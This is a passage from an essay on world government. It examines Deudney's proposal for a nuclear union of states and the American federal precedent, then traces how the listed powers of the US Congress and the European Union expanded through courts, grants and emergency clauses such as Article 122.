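Slave states and free states watched each other much as the powers of Europe did. Congress admitted new states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri, to keep the two sides level in the Senate. By 1859 two free states in a row, Minnesota and Oregon, had joined. Deudney notes that the South then seemed unable to recover its position unless slavery expanded into the Caribbean. Eleven states seceded after Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, and the war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people and ended the Philadelphian system. The historian James McPherson, whom Deudney cites, observes that "the United States" was a plural noun before the war and a singular one after it.

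Slavery is the most serious objection to using this union as a model. The union's vetoes protected minorities, but slaveholders were the minority that gained the most from them, and enslaved people had no veto. AEI's *Slavery, Equality, and the American Revolution* argues that federalism also sheltered the antislavery movement in the northern states, where the movement resisted southern efforts to nationalise slavery and eventually produced the Republican Party.

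Both accounts can be true, but the theory's own test is whether an order protects people from physical violence, and by 1860 the system was failing that test for nearly four million enslaved people. Negarchy restrains only its parties, so a world union of the same kind might protect governments from one another without protecting the subjects of a brutal one. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's alliance of princes had the same problem.

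Deudney suggests that the vast frontier let Americans get the land they wanted by migration and purchase, without the popular imperialism of ancient Athens. Yet his notes record numerous acts of aggression against the peoples who already lived there. *Review Essay* reports that the political theorist Adam Dahl goes further, arguing that American federalism was a way of organising a settler empire. If peace among the states depended on taking land from others, a world union could not copy it, because it would have no frontier. But expansion also helped to destroy that peace, since each new territory reopened the question of slavery.

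The states also had the common language and legal tradition that Reinhold Niebuhr had stressed, and the world has neither. Deudney remarks in a note that if ethnic identity had caused the American Revolution, the French Canadians would have been the ones to rebel. That is a fair point about the Revolution, but the French Canadians also stayed out of the union, as Niebuhr would have expected. Another advantage was the Atlantic, which kept European armies at a distance and let the union manage with a small army. This advantage carries over better, since a world union would have no foreign enemy.

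In *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that the system could work internationally. Deudney claims only that it may have surprising relevance for the European Union and the control of nuclear weapons. The American case shows that an order without a central monopoly of force can enforce laws for several decades among neighbours with much in common, but it is a single case that ended in civil war, so it cannot show that negarchy lasts.

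### Why nuclear weapons block the old route to a state

Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but also block the usual way of leaving it. They create intense violence interdependence across the planet, so he expects either some form of authoritative world government or a catastrophic war. In the past, people left anarchy when one group became militarily dominant and subdued the rest. Today a country losing a war can destroy the winner, so conquest is much harder than destruction.

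Conquest was briefly a possible route to a world state. After the Second World War, the American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. The monopoly ended in 1949. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* describes strategists who think that accurate weapons and missile defences might one day give the United States reliable superiority over every nuclear rival. If they are right, conquest could become possible again. Deudney's argument depends on the present state of weapons technology, so a new technology could overturn it.

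States have also formed to meet an outside threat, and the world has none unless people colonise space. This removes a motive for uniting, but Craig explains that Deudney also sees an advantage in it. A world government would need no foreign policy or army for external defence, so its designers could leave out the parts of a state that most endanger its own people. They would still have to decide how to deal with a member that rearmed.

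The claim that nuclear anarchy is intolerable is open to dispute. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that fear of retaliation would keep nuclear powers at peace, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deudney replies that this record owes a good deal to luck. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people realised at the time, there have been accidents with the weapons, and a cult or criminal gang that acquired a bomb might have a motive to use it. In a large nuclear war, soot from burning cities could also block sunlight and ruin harvests, even for the side that started it.

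Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot settle the argument. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is about 92 percent. Eighty years of peace would therefore be unsurprising at either rate. Over the next century, though, the higher rate makes a nuclear war more likely than not, while the lower one puts the chance at about 10 percent. Deudney admits that nobody has good grounds for saying how likely nuclear use is.

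Deudney also argues that nuclear weapons do harm even without a war. States that must be able to retaliate within minutes leave the decision to very few people, often one, and keep much about the weapons secret. Fear of other countries thus makes a country's own government more despotic, and Deudney wants to remedy both the fear and the despotism.

### The nuclear union

In a 2024 chapter, Deudney proposes a union of states under a nuclear constitution. No member would be allowed to keep nuclear weapons deployed. Ideally, no international body would have more than minimal means of violence either. The union would be confederal, and its terms would explicitly allow members to withdraw.

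Deudney uses the term "whole earth security", also the title of his 1983 book, for an order that would regulate only the technologies of mass destruction that made the superpowers so dangerous, and keep weapons out of areas beyond national territory. Realists like to compare states to billiard balls, which can collide without much damage. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have turned them into eggs, and that the sensible response is an egg carton, which keeps them apart, rather than a bigger billiard ball.

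Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Deudney says that the world's stock of these materials would roughly fill a high school basketball gymnasium, and that their radiation makes them detectable. The union would begin with a complete global inventory, an end to plutonium production and less uranium enrichment. The inventory would have to be extremely accurate, because the world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. An error of 1 percent could miss enough plutonium for more than 600 bombs.

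Deudney prefers recessed arsenals. The members would dismantle every deployed weapon, but the nuclear states would keep the means of rebuilding weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with defences against aircraft and missiles. The sites would be alike in every member country, and the members would monitor one another's. This would "lengthen the fuse", the time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to do it. Deudney expects the nuclear states to resist two alternatives, giving the remaining capability to a global military guardian and disposing of the material by burning it in reactors or burying it.

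A little arithmetic shows why the sites should be alike. If a cheat needs *v* days to rebuild, the others need *r* days, and they notice *d* days after the cheat has started, then the cheat is the only nuclear power for

*d* + *r* − *v* days.

Identical sites reduce the advantage of cheating to the delay in noticing it. If every country needs sixty days to rebuild its weapons and the others notice the cheating after five, the cheat's monopoly lasts five days. If the cheat needs only twenty days while the others still need sixty, it lasts forty-five. The plan descends from the strategic balance in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and Deudney traces it through the writer Jonathan Schell to Robert Oppenheimer. Schell argued that deterrence would persist in a world without assembled weapons because countries could make them again.

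The balance would fail if a country had kept a secret stock of bombs outside the inventory. A dozen hidden bombs would also matter far more if nobody else had any than they do now, when there are thousands.

A missile can cross the world in less than an hour, which leaves no time for a committee to deliberate. Once the weapons are disassembled and kept apart from fast delivery systems, there is time for more than one person or body to approve their use. Deudney calls these people or bodies concurrent authorities, but he does not specify who they should be. Luis Cabrera, who interviewed him in 2016, described a version from *Bounding Power* in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under certain conditions, so it could block a launch but not order one.

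Each member would amend its own constitution in the same way, so that the restraints became domestic law everywhere and the union needed no general enforcer. But a ruler who can change the constitution to stay in office could probably also remove its restraints on nuclear weapons. China removed its presidential term limits in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could run again. Craig doubts that illiberal nuclear powers would join, because he thinks the order would amount to a Pax Americana.

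Leaders and officials would lose part of their legal immunity and could personally face criminal trial for breaking the nuclear rules. Courts with universal jurisdiction over these offences would be open to everyone, and police everywhere would follow uniform standards. Because its law would apply directly to individuals, the union would have one important feature of a federation, even though its members could leave.

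The similar courts in the Clark–Sohn plan would have had a large peace force behind them, but Deudney's would have to rely on national police, as the International Criminal Court already does. In September 2024 Mongolia, a member of that court, hosted Putin despite the court's warrant for his arrest.

**Tests and laboratories.** States would publish the results of their weapons tests or, preferably, test only in cooperation with all other states. They would also open their weapons laboratories, an idea Deudney takes from the physicist Niels Bohr. His model is Antarctica, where a treaty combines disarmament and open science with inspections at short notice. This part of the design has the least clear limits, because it would cover not only finished weapons but also research that might lead to new ones, and somebody would have to decide which research to include.

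Deudney proposes that schools in every member country teach a common course on nuclear weapons and their effects, and that leaders meet periodically to pledge allegiance to the union's constitution. He also suggests exploding a nuclear weapon in a remote place from time to time, with those who have authority over nuclear weapons sitting as close as is safe. The proposal is strange, but it addresses a real problem, because the longer the restraints succeed, the fewer leaders will have any idea of what they prevent.

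### Restraint before government

The federalists proposed many checks and balances for a world state, but Deudney thinks none of them seemed strong enough to rely on. The checks would have had to hold from the first day against a body already stronger than all its members.

Deudney's union would grow out of successive steps of arms control, each reducing what anyone can do. Its members would never have to give the centre superior force and hope it would not be misused. Its rules would mostly state what nobody may do, whereas the lists of powers in Clarence Streit's constitution and the Chicago draft set out what a strong government could do. A central body that ignored the union's rules would have little force with which to exploit the breach.

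The two designs would also fail in different ways. A world state that escaped its restraints could become a despotism with no other state outside it. If the nuclear union broke down, the world would return to anarchy, but the union's members would need time to rebuild their weapons. Deudney borrows the engineers' phrase "graceful degradation" for a system that loses its functions gradually instead of all at once. The explicit right to withdraw should also help. The American Constitution did not say whether a state could leave, and the North and South fought a war over it.

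A return to anarchy could still be disastrous. If one country began to rebuild, the others would have to rebuild too, and whichever expected to finish first might be tempted to attack before the rest caught up. Deudney's hardened sites and their defences should reduce that temptation. It is hard to know whether the extra weeks would calm governments or frighten them, because no nuclear powers have been in that position.

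### Deudney's doubts about getting there

Deudney's republican security theory describes what security requires, but he does not predict that people will achieve it. In his 2024 chapter, he says the prospects for reviving serious arms control are dim. The United States has withdrawn from several landmark treaties, its relations with Russia are at their worst since the most dangerous years of the Cold War, and China and India are enlarging their nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could not run past February 2026 under its own terms.

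Arms control was more successful in the late 1980s. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the view that nuclear weapons threatened all of humanity and required a new world order. Ronald Reagan also disliked the weapons, and the two leaders' diplomacy led to deep reductions. Deudney takes this as evidence that one-world ideas can guide the leaders of the most heavily armed states. But Reagan and Gorbachev's successors let much of the settlement unravel, which is evidence that it depended heavily on the two men.

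Deudney used to share the common expectation that a nuclear war would finally shock governments into reform. By 2016 he was less confident, and thought that nuclear use might set off a long period of further arms racing and nuclear use. The only precedent supports him, because the Baruch plan still failed after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and an arms race followed.

Deudney sees one place to start, with the countries that have no nuclear weapons and support the treaty banning them. They could adopt the union's education and ceremonies among themselves, then press the nuclear states to join. They need nobody's permission, but they have no arsenals to dismantle or launch decisions to share.

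## Have lists of powers held in the United States and the European Union?

Clarence Streit, Grenville Clark and most other designers of a limited world authority relied on a closed list of powers. Two large unions have used such lists long enough to test the idea. The US Constitution has listed the powers of Congress since 1789, and treaties have listed those of the European institutions since 1958. Both central authorities now do far more than a reader of the original lists would have guessed. Lawyers call this competence creep, the growth of a central authority's powers beyond its list without a formal amendment.

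### The American list

While the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, James Madison promised in *The Federalist No. 45* (1788) that the federal government's powers would be "few and defined" and those of the states "numerous and indefinite". The federal powers would mostly concern war, peace, negotiation and foreign trade. In the same essay, he also expected state officers to do some of the union's work, and estimated that any district with a federal tax collector would have at least thirty or forty state officers.

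The Constitution does not mention a national bank, and Madison told Congress in 1791 that it had no power to create one. In 1816, after a war had left federal finances in disorder, he, as president, signed the charter of a second national bank. Maryland tried to tax it, and the Supreme Court ruled for the bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a bank was a convenient means of using Congress's listed powers to tax, borrow and pay for armies, and that Congress could pass all laws "necessary and proper" for using those powers. Streit later copied that phrase into his own constitution.

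Marshall also noticed that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, omits the word "expressly". Under the Articles of Confederation, the states had kept every power that they did not "expressly" delegate. Marshall concluded from the omission that Congress could have implied powers too.

Congress's power over commerce "among the several States" stretched furthest. In 1941 federal quotas allowed Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to harvest 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, used part of the crop to feed his own animals, and faced a penalty of $117.11. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld the penalty, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it, and that many farmers doing the same would together lower the national price. Almost any activity affects a national market when everyone who does it is counted together.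 In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to two Californian patients who used cannabis at home, as state law allowed, and had not bought it. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that if Congress could regulate this, "it can regulate virtually anything".

The Court had read the clause more narrowly until 1937, when President Franklin Roosevelt was threatening to add friendly judges. An opinion essay, the Independence Institute's *Flowers Foods v. Brock* (2026), places the change in the 1940s and says the justices made it "under extreme political pressure".

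Congress can also pay states to do things it might not be able to order. In 1984 it decided to withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota argued that the Constitution left drinking ages to the states. The Court replied in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that the state was free to refuse the money. By the following year every state had a drinking age of 21.

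A treaty can lengthen the list as well. Two federal courts had rejected a 1913 law protecting migratory birds because they found no listed power to support it. The United States then signed a treaty on the birds with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Joining a world authority could therefore give Congress more power over the American states, even if the authority kept strictly to its list. Similarly, federal prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and letterbox. In 2014 the Court overturned her conviction by reading the law narrowly, without reconsidering *Missouri v. Holland*.

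US federal spending was about 3 percent of GDP in the late 1920s and about 23 percent in 2025. Spending is only a rough measure of power, but much of the money now pays for pensions and health insurance, neither of which is on the Constitution's list of powers. Congress funds them under its power to tax and spend for the "general welfare".

### Partial reversals

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. It was the first time in almost sixty years that the Court had found a law to exceed Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Congress passed the ban again the next year, but limited it to guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce. Nearly every gun in the country meets that requirement, and appeals courts have upheld the new version.

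In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to President Obama's health care law, five justices agreed that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, but the Court upheld the requirement because the penalty counted as a tax. The ruling had more practical effect on conditional grants. Congress had threatened to end all federal funding for Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, in any state that did not extend it to more of them. The highway money in *Dole* was less than half of 1 percent of South Dakota's budget, whereas Medicaid grants made up more than 10 percent of an average state's. The Court called the threat "a gun to the head" and made the expansion optional. Ten states still had not accepted it in 2025.

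The Supreme Court's most recent rulings have barely changed the reach of Congress's listed powers. The National Governors Association's *2025-2026 U.S. Supreme Court Term*, a summary of the main decisions affecting states, includes none decided on the commerce power. The most prominent case on a listed power was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Court held in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. According to Rice, in *The Supreme Court Draws the Line at Trump's Tariffs*, Chief Justice John Roberts treated the case as a question of who controls the taxing power, and answered that Congress does. The ruling protects Congress's power from the president but returns none to the states. The commentator Rob Natelson points out that the Court was interpreting a statute, and that the challengers did not argue that the tariffs were unconstitutional.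 He thinks the challengers may have known how reluctant the justices are to find that Congress has exceeded its powers.

*Landor v. Louisiana* narrowed the conditions Congress can attach to federal funds. The case concerned a religious freedom law that applies to prisons receiving those funds. The National Governors Association reports that the Court held state employees owe damages under the law only if they personally and knowingly consented to that liability.

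### The European list

Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that its members give it in the treaties, and the members keep the rest. Since 2009 the treaties have divided the EU's powers into those that only it may use, those it shares with its members, and those it may use only to support them. This list is tidier than the American one, but several of the most important clauses define the EU's power by a goal it may pursue.

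Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules by majority vote so that its internal market works properly. The EU has used it for subjects as different as mobile roaming charges, cigarettes and artificial intelligence, because almost any difference between national rules can hinder trade a little.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found a limit to the EU's powers in 2000, when it annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising, including on posters and café parasols. The EU had adopted the ban under what is now Article 114, and Germany sued after losing the vote. The Court ruled that banning advertising on café parasols did not help goods or services cross borders, and that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. It also noted that another article excluded harmonising laws to protect health.

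The EU responded with a narrower ban, covering newspapers, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, and the Court upheld it in 2006. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill later called the Court's case law a "drafting guide", because lawmakers could learn from it which words to use. The same could be said of *Lopez*. But the Tobacco Advertising ruling also had a lasting effect, because it left posters to the member states, and Germany allowed cigarette billboards until 2022.

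Article 352 looks far more open-ended. It lets the EU act towards any objective in the treaties, even where they provide no specific power. In the 1970s the member governments used its predecessor to make environmental policy, which was not on the list, including a 1979 law protecting wild birds, the same subject that had led Congress to use its treaty power. Yet Article 352 has become less important than Article 114, probably because every government must agree before the EU can use it. Since 2009 a German government has also needed an act of parliament before it can vote yes. In 1996 the Court of Justice refused to let the EU use this power to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because it regarded joining as a constitutional change.

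The EU's power to make treaties grew out of its power to make laws. In the ERTA case of 1971, which concerned an international agreement on lorry drivers' hours, the Court ruled that once the Community had adopted common rules on a subject, its members could no longer sign treaties that affected those rules. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, the reverse happens, and a treaty can give the US federal government a new power at home. A union with both rules could use its laws to gain treaty powers and its treaties to gain lawmaking powers.

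In 2026 the Court held for the first time that a member can breach the EU's founding values themselves, as well as its laws. *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), from the Swedish policy institute SIEPS, praises the Court for requiring serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights. It argues that this high threshold preserves conferral, the principle that the EU has only the powers its members give it. But values such as dignity and equality have no obvious boundary, so the protection depends on later judges keeping the threshold high.

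### What national parliaments can do about it

Under subsidiarity, national governments and parliaments can also argue that they could do a job well enough themselves, even if it is on the EU's list. Since 2009 national parliaments have been able to make this argument before a law passes.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first sends the draft to every national parliament in all the official languages. One such letter, the Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2)* (2025), gives them eight weeks to reply. A parliament that objects sends a "reasoned opinion" explaining why national action would be enough. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two, so there are 54 votes in all.

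Objections from national parliaments trigger a yellow card if they reach a third of the parliaments' votes, or a quarter for police and criminal justice. The Commission must then review its proposal, but it may keep the text unchanged if it gives reasons. For ordinary legislation, objections with more than half of the votes trigger an orange card. If the Commission persists, a majority in the European Parliament or 55 percent of the governments can reject the proposal at once. National parliaments have never triggered an orange card, and by the end of 2024 they had issued three yellow cards.

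| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Commission's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it, but denied any breach of subsidiarity | No law |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | Twenty members set up the office in 2017 without the others |
| Pay for workers posted abroad, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | Amended law passed in 2018 |

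Even the one apparent success, the withdrawal of the strike proposal, is doubtful. The proposal relied on Article 352, so any single government could have vetoed it, and the Commission said it was withdrawing the text for lack of political support. The second card did not stop the prosecutor's office, though countries that disliked the office could stay out of it. Most of the parliaments that objected to the third proposal came from central and eastern Europe, but only the governments of Hungary and Poland voted against the amended law in 2018.

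The European Parliament has acknowledged that the procedure is too cumbersome and proposed allowing twelve weeks. A conference of parliamentary committees also asked for a lower threshold. Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposed this, saying it would require a change to the treaties. More time would help parliaments coordinate, but it would not solve a deeper problem. In most member countries the government controls a majority in parliament, so parliament has little reason to object to a law that the government supports in Brussels.

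A parliament can also go to court after a law has passed. The first such challenge came from a minority of the French National Assembly, against an EU law that requires members to share responsibility for asylum seekers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarises the advice Tamara Ćapeta gave the judges in June 2026. She wanted them to demand specific reasons why each law needs EU action, but she found the reasons in this case sound and recommended dismissing the challenge.

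She also advised that a parliament using this procedure may argue only that the members could have handled the matter themselves, not that the treaties gave the EU no power to act. If the judges agree, parliaments will be unable to use the special subsidiarity procedure to defend the list of powers.

### The emergency article

None of these parliamentary checks applies to Article 122, which has become the EU's main emergency power. Its first paragraph lets the Council, where the member governments vote, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when goods such as energy are in severely disrupted supply. The second paragraph covers financial help for a country in serious difficulty. The Council can act by qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's people. The European Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122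 TFEU* (2025) notes that the Parliament has no role under either paragraph. National parliaments cannot issue a yellow card either, because the measures are executive acts and not legislation.

*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) counts five regulations adopted under that article in the twelve years before 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two more in 2025. One of the 2022 regulations, which Exxon challenged in court, made energy companies pay a levy on unusually high profits, although EU tax laws normally need every government's consent.

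The first regulation of 2025 created Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers governments loans for military equipment. Agence Europe's *MEPs deplore European Commission's decision to use Article 122 of TFEU* gives the total as €150 billion. The European Parliament's legal committee decided unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. A September 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, objected that SAFE makes long-term changes to European defence, which an emergency clause cannot support. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, places the scheme between emergency help and ordinary industrial policy.

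The Parliament asked the Court to annul the regulation in August 2025, according to a note by the Council's lawyers (Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union C-560/25*). It supported the loans, however, and asked the Court to keep them in effect until it ruled (European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*). The lending went ahead, and by June 2026 European officials were already arguing over a second version (Euronews' *The path to SAFE II*, 2026). The first round finished in October with a loan to Hungary (Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan*). A victory for the Parliament would come too late to prevent the spending it had called unlawful.

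The second regulation of 2025 kept the Russian central bank's assets frozen. The EU had frozen them in 2022 as a foreign policy sanction, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money, about €210 billion according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia challenges EU decision to indefinitely freeze sovereign assets*. Verfassungsblog reports that the Council moved the freeze to Article 122 on 12 December 2025, outvoting Hungary and Slovakia.

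The old freeze would have ended without a new decision, but the new one continues until a qualified majority votes to lift it on a proposal from the Commission. Four or more governments representing over 35 percent of the EU's population can keep it in place.

The Council had to link foreign reserves to economic difficulties, the subject of the article it relied on. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage inside the EU. The sabotage would disrupt European economies, and a longer war would create uncertainty and force governments to spend more on Ukraine. The regulation's only sentence on subsidiarity states that the members could not achieve the aim well enough alone. Ćapeta criticised this kind of formula six months later.

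The freeze was useful, and it would have been strange to let one government hand a huge sum to a country that was attacking the EU's neighbour. The economic argument is also plausible up to a point. But Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) concludes that the measure breaches conferral, and it is probably right that the measure is mainly foreign policy. If two steps of cause and effect are enough to turn foreign policy into economic policy, the unanimity rule for foreign policy won't protect a government once a large majority wants to avoid the rule.

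According to Kreilinger, Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement to the minutes that the decision should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Three days later the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using Article 122 again to decide how to spend the proceeds.

Hungary and the Russian central bank both challenged the freeze in court in early 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) and Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Under a regulation of February 2026, the EU reserves the right to use the frozen assets to service a loan to Ukraine, according to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*. Each decision that relies on the freeze, like this one,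 makes annulling it more disruptive.

Treating the freeze as economic policy may at least make it easier for judges to review. Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés* reports that in September 2026 an EU court declined to examine a separate decision to spend the profits from the frozen assets on Ukraine's army, because that decision involved political and strategic choices in foreign policy.

### Why both lists loosened

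The clauses that expanded most name a goal, such as a working market or a stable economy, and leave the means open. Almost any activity can affect such a goal through some chain of cause and effect. Filburn fed his own wheat to his animals, so he bought less wheat, which lowered the price. If the Russian central bank recovered its reserves, Russia could pay for more sabotage, which would raise costs for European governments. A court that asks only whether such a link is plausible will rarely find that a law falls outside the clause.

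Madison was right that war and danger would enlarge the federal government. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that each emergency leaves government larger than before, like a ratchet. American figures support his argument only in part. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, but was back to about 11 percent in 1948. The Depression had made a more lasting difference, and Congress created two of the largest programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, in 1965, a prosperous year. In Europe it has become harder to say when an emergency begins and ends. The EU created SAFE in response to a threat that the programme's supporters expect to last for many years.

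Grants let a central authority influence policy on subjects it cannot regulate directly. The EU's recovery fund, which governments approved after the pandemic began in 2020, paid members in instalments as they completed agreed reforms. These included changes to pensions, labour law and the courts that the EU could hardly have ordered. Accepting the money was voluntary, as it was with South Dakota's highway funds, but refusing is harder when a country's own taxpayers have helped to fund the grants and every other member is taking them.

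The members often want the centre to act. In 1941, 81 percent of the wheat growers who voted approved the quotas that Filburn exceeded. National governments sit in the Council and vote for most of the EU laws that critics describe as creep. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary sued to overturn one use of Article 122, and under a new government it borrowed €5.4 billion through another. A majority of the members, who are supposed to guard the list, will usually prefer a useful law to a strict reading of it, and the burden falls on those they outvote.

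### Did the members agree to it?

Much of the growth in central power had formal consent, so it was not competence creep. Three-quarters of the states had ratified the Sixteenth Amendment by 1913, allowing the federal income tax that pays for much of today's federal spending. Every EU member ratified the treaties that added environmental protection, a common currency and police cooperation.

Some of the creep was also valuable. Congress relied on the commerce power in 1964 to ban racial segregation in hotels and restaurants, because earlier rulings had limited its other options. A stricter reading of the list would have protected the segregated businesses. Neither an American state nor a European country could have protected migrating birds on its own, because the birds cross borders.

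However, members often consented only after the fact. When they gave the EU a formal power over the environment in 1986, it had already been passing environmental laws for more than a decade, and a government that objected would have had to undo laws on which people relied. Even a useful law can be unpredictable, which matters to a state deciding whether to join a weapons inspectorate. That state would want to know what the inspectors might be doing in fifty years, and the American and European lists would have been poor guides to how powers would be used that far ahead.

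The gradual expansion of central powers did not turn the United States or the European Union into a despotism. Both had free elections, a critical press and member states with their own governments, which probably did more than the lists of powers to keep people free. This record is reassuring for federations of democracies, but a world authority would have to include governments that do not hold free elections.

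The EU's defenders have a stronger argument when they point out how small it is. Its regular budget has stayed at around 1 percent of its members' income for decades, while national governments spend about half of GDP. The Commission employs some 32,000 people, fewer than the city of Paris does. It depends on national officials to collect customs duties, inspect farms and apply nearly all EU rules.

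The EU's small budget has limited some kinds of power much more than others. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that a small budget gives the EU a reason to regulate, because companies and national governments pay the cost of obeying its rules. A world authority with a tiny staff could likewise issue rules that cost other people a great deal, but it could not easily maintain a large police force or buy the loyalty of millions of people.

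### The limits that lasted

Naming a forbidden subject has protected members' powers better than a general promise to leave matters to them. The EU treaties exclude "pay" from the EU's power over working conditions. When Denmark challenged a law on minimum wages, the Court of Justice upheld most of it in November 2025 but struck out the parts that interfered directly with how members set pay. The exclusion of health laws had earlier helped Germany in the Tobacco Advertising case. The judges read the exclusion narrowly in both cases, but still struck down at least part of each law.

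Clauses that name an act and the person who may perform it have held better still. The EU's police agency, Europol, can analyse data and support investigations, but the treaty leaves coercive measures entirely to national authorities. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, describes a June 2026 Commission proposal to widen Europol's cooperation with companies, its access to data and its presence in member countries without fixing its weak accountability. Bellaert nevertheless judges that a European FBI is far off. Europol has grown where the treaty is loosely worded, but its officers still cannot make arrests.

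Numerical limits on a power are harder to stretch than stated purposes. The EU cannot raise its ceiling on revenue from the members unless all of them approve the change under their own constitutions, as they did in 2020 to support borrowing for the recovery fund. Clark and Sohn's cap of 2 percent of world output would have needed similar protection. Unanimity has protected members well on the EU's budget and Article 352. It failed on the Russian assets because the EU could act under Article 122, which has a lower voting requirement.

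Among the material limits, dependence on the members' officials has the best record. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out its programmes. This has limited enforcement of the federal cannabis ban. The Court upheld Congress's power to impose the ban in *Raich*, but state and local police had always made nearly all the arrests, and the federal government had too few agents to replace them. By 2025, 24 states had legalised recreational use while the federal ban remained. This was partly a choice, because Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money against state medical cannabis programmes since 2014. But the choice would have been harder to make, or easier to reverse, if federal agents had been doing the work. State and local governments still employ about seven times as many civilians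 as the federal government, which is well short of Madison's thirty or forty to one but enough for this limit to matter.

The European Union still depends on its member states for money, whereas the income tax gave the US federal government its own source of revenue. A weapons inspectorate could copy the European arrangement with a charter that names the materials inspectors may remove, leaves arrests to national police and fixes its budget at a share of national contributions that only a unanimous vote could raise.

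The drawback of such an arrangement appears when a member refuses to cooperate. In 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking EU asylum law. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary. An inspectorate could not collect a fine that way from a great power that received no money from it.

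## Who would rule on whether the authority had exceeded its powers?

Suppose weapons inspectors want to search a vaccine laboratory. The host government says vaccines are outside their mandate, and the inspectors reply that the same research could produce a weapon. The umpire problem is the question of who should settle this dispute. If the authority's own court decides, the authority is judging its own limits, but if the government may decide, any government with something to hide will rule the search unlawful.

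Americans argued about who should settle such disputes before they ratified their Constitution. James Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 39* (1788) that the deciding tribunal would belong to the general government, but he trusted the usual precautions to keep it impartial. An opponent of ratification who signed himself Brutus predicted in *Brutus, no. 11* (1788) that the judges would "lean strongly in favour of the general government". He expected them to shrink the states' powers silently, one case at a time, with no appeal from their rulings.

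Thirty-five years later, in the letter *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1823), Madison considered the alternatives. Asking the people to settle every dispute in a convention would be too slow and expensive. If each state could make the final decision, the Constitution would mean different things in different states, and one state could draw the rest into a foreign quarrel. If federal and state courts contradicted each other, the federal marshal's men would end up fighting the state sheriff's men. Negotiation would fail whenever a state was stubborn.

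That left the Supreme Court, which Madison still preferred, although he conceded that it had shown "a propensity to enlarge the general authority". If the abuse became serious, he wanted the nation to reform the court rather than appeal to another authority each time.

### A central court

Brutus was largely right that the judges would side with the federal government, as the history of the commerce power shows. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise tended to side with the EU. The legal scholars Daniel Sarmiento and Joseph Weiler otherwise admire the court, but in *The EU Judiciary After Weiss* (2020) they call this tendency its one blind spot. They think its case law amounts to a rule that the EU has the power whenever there is doubt.

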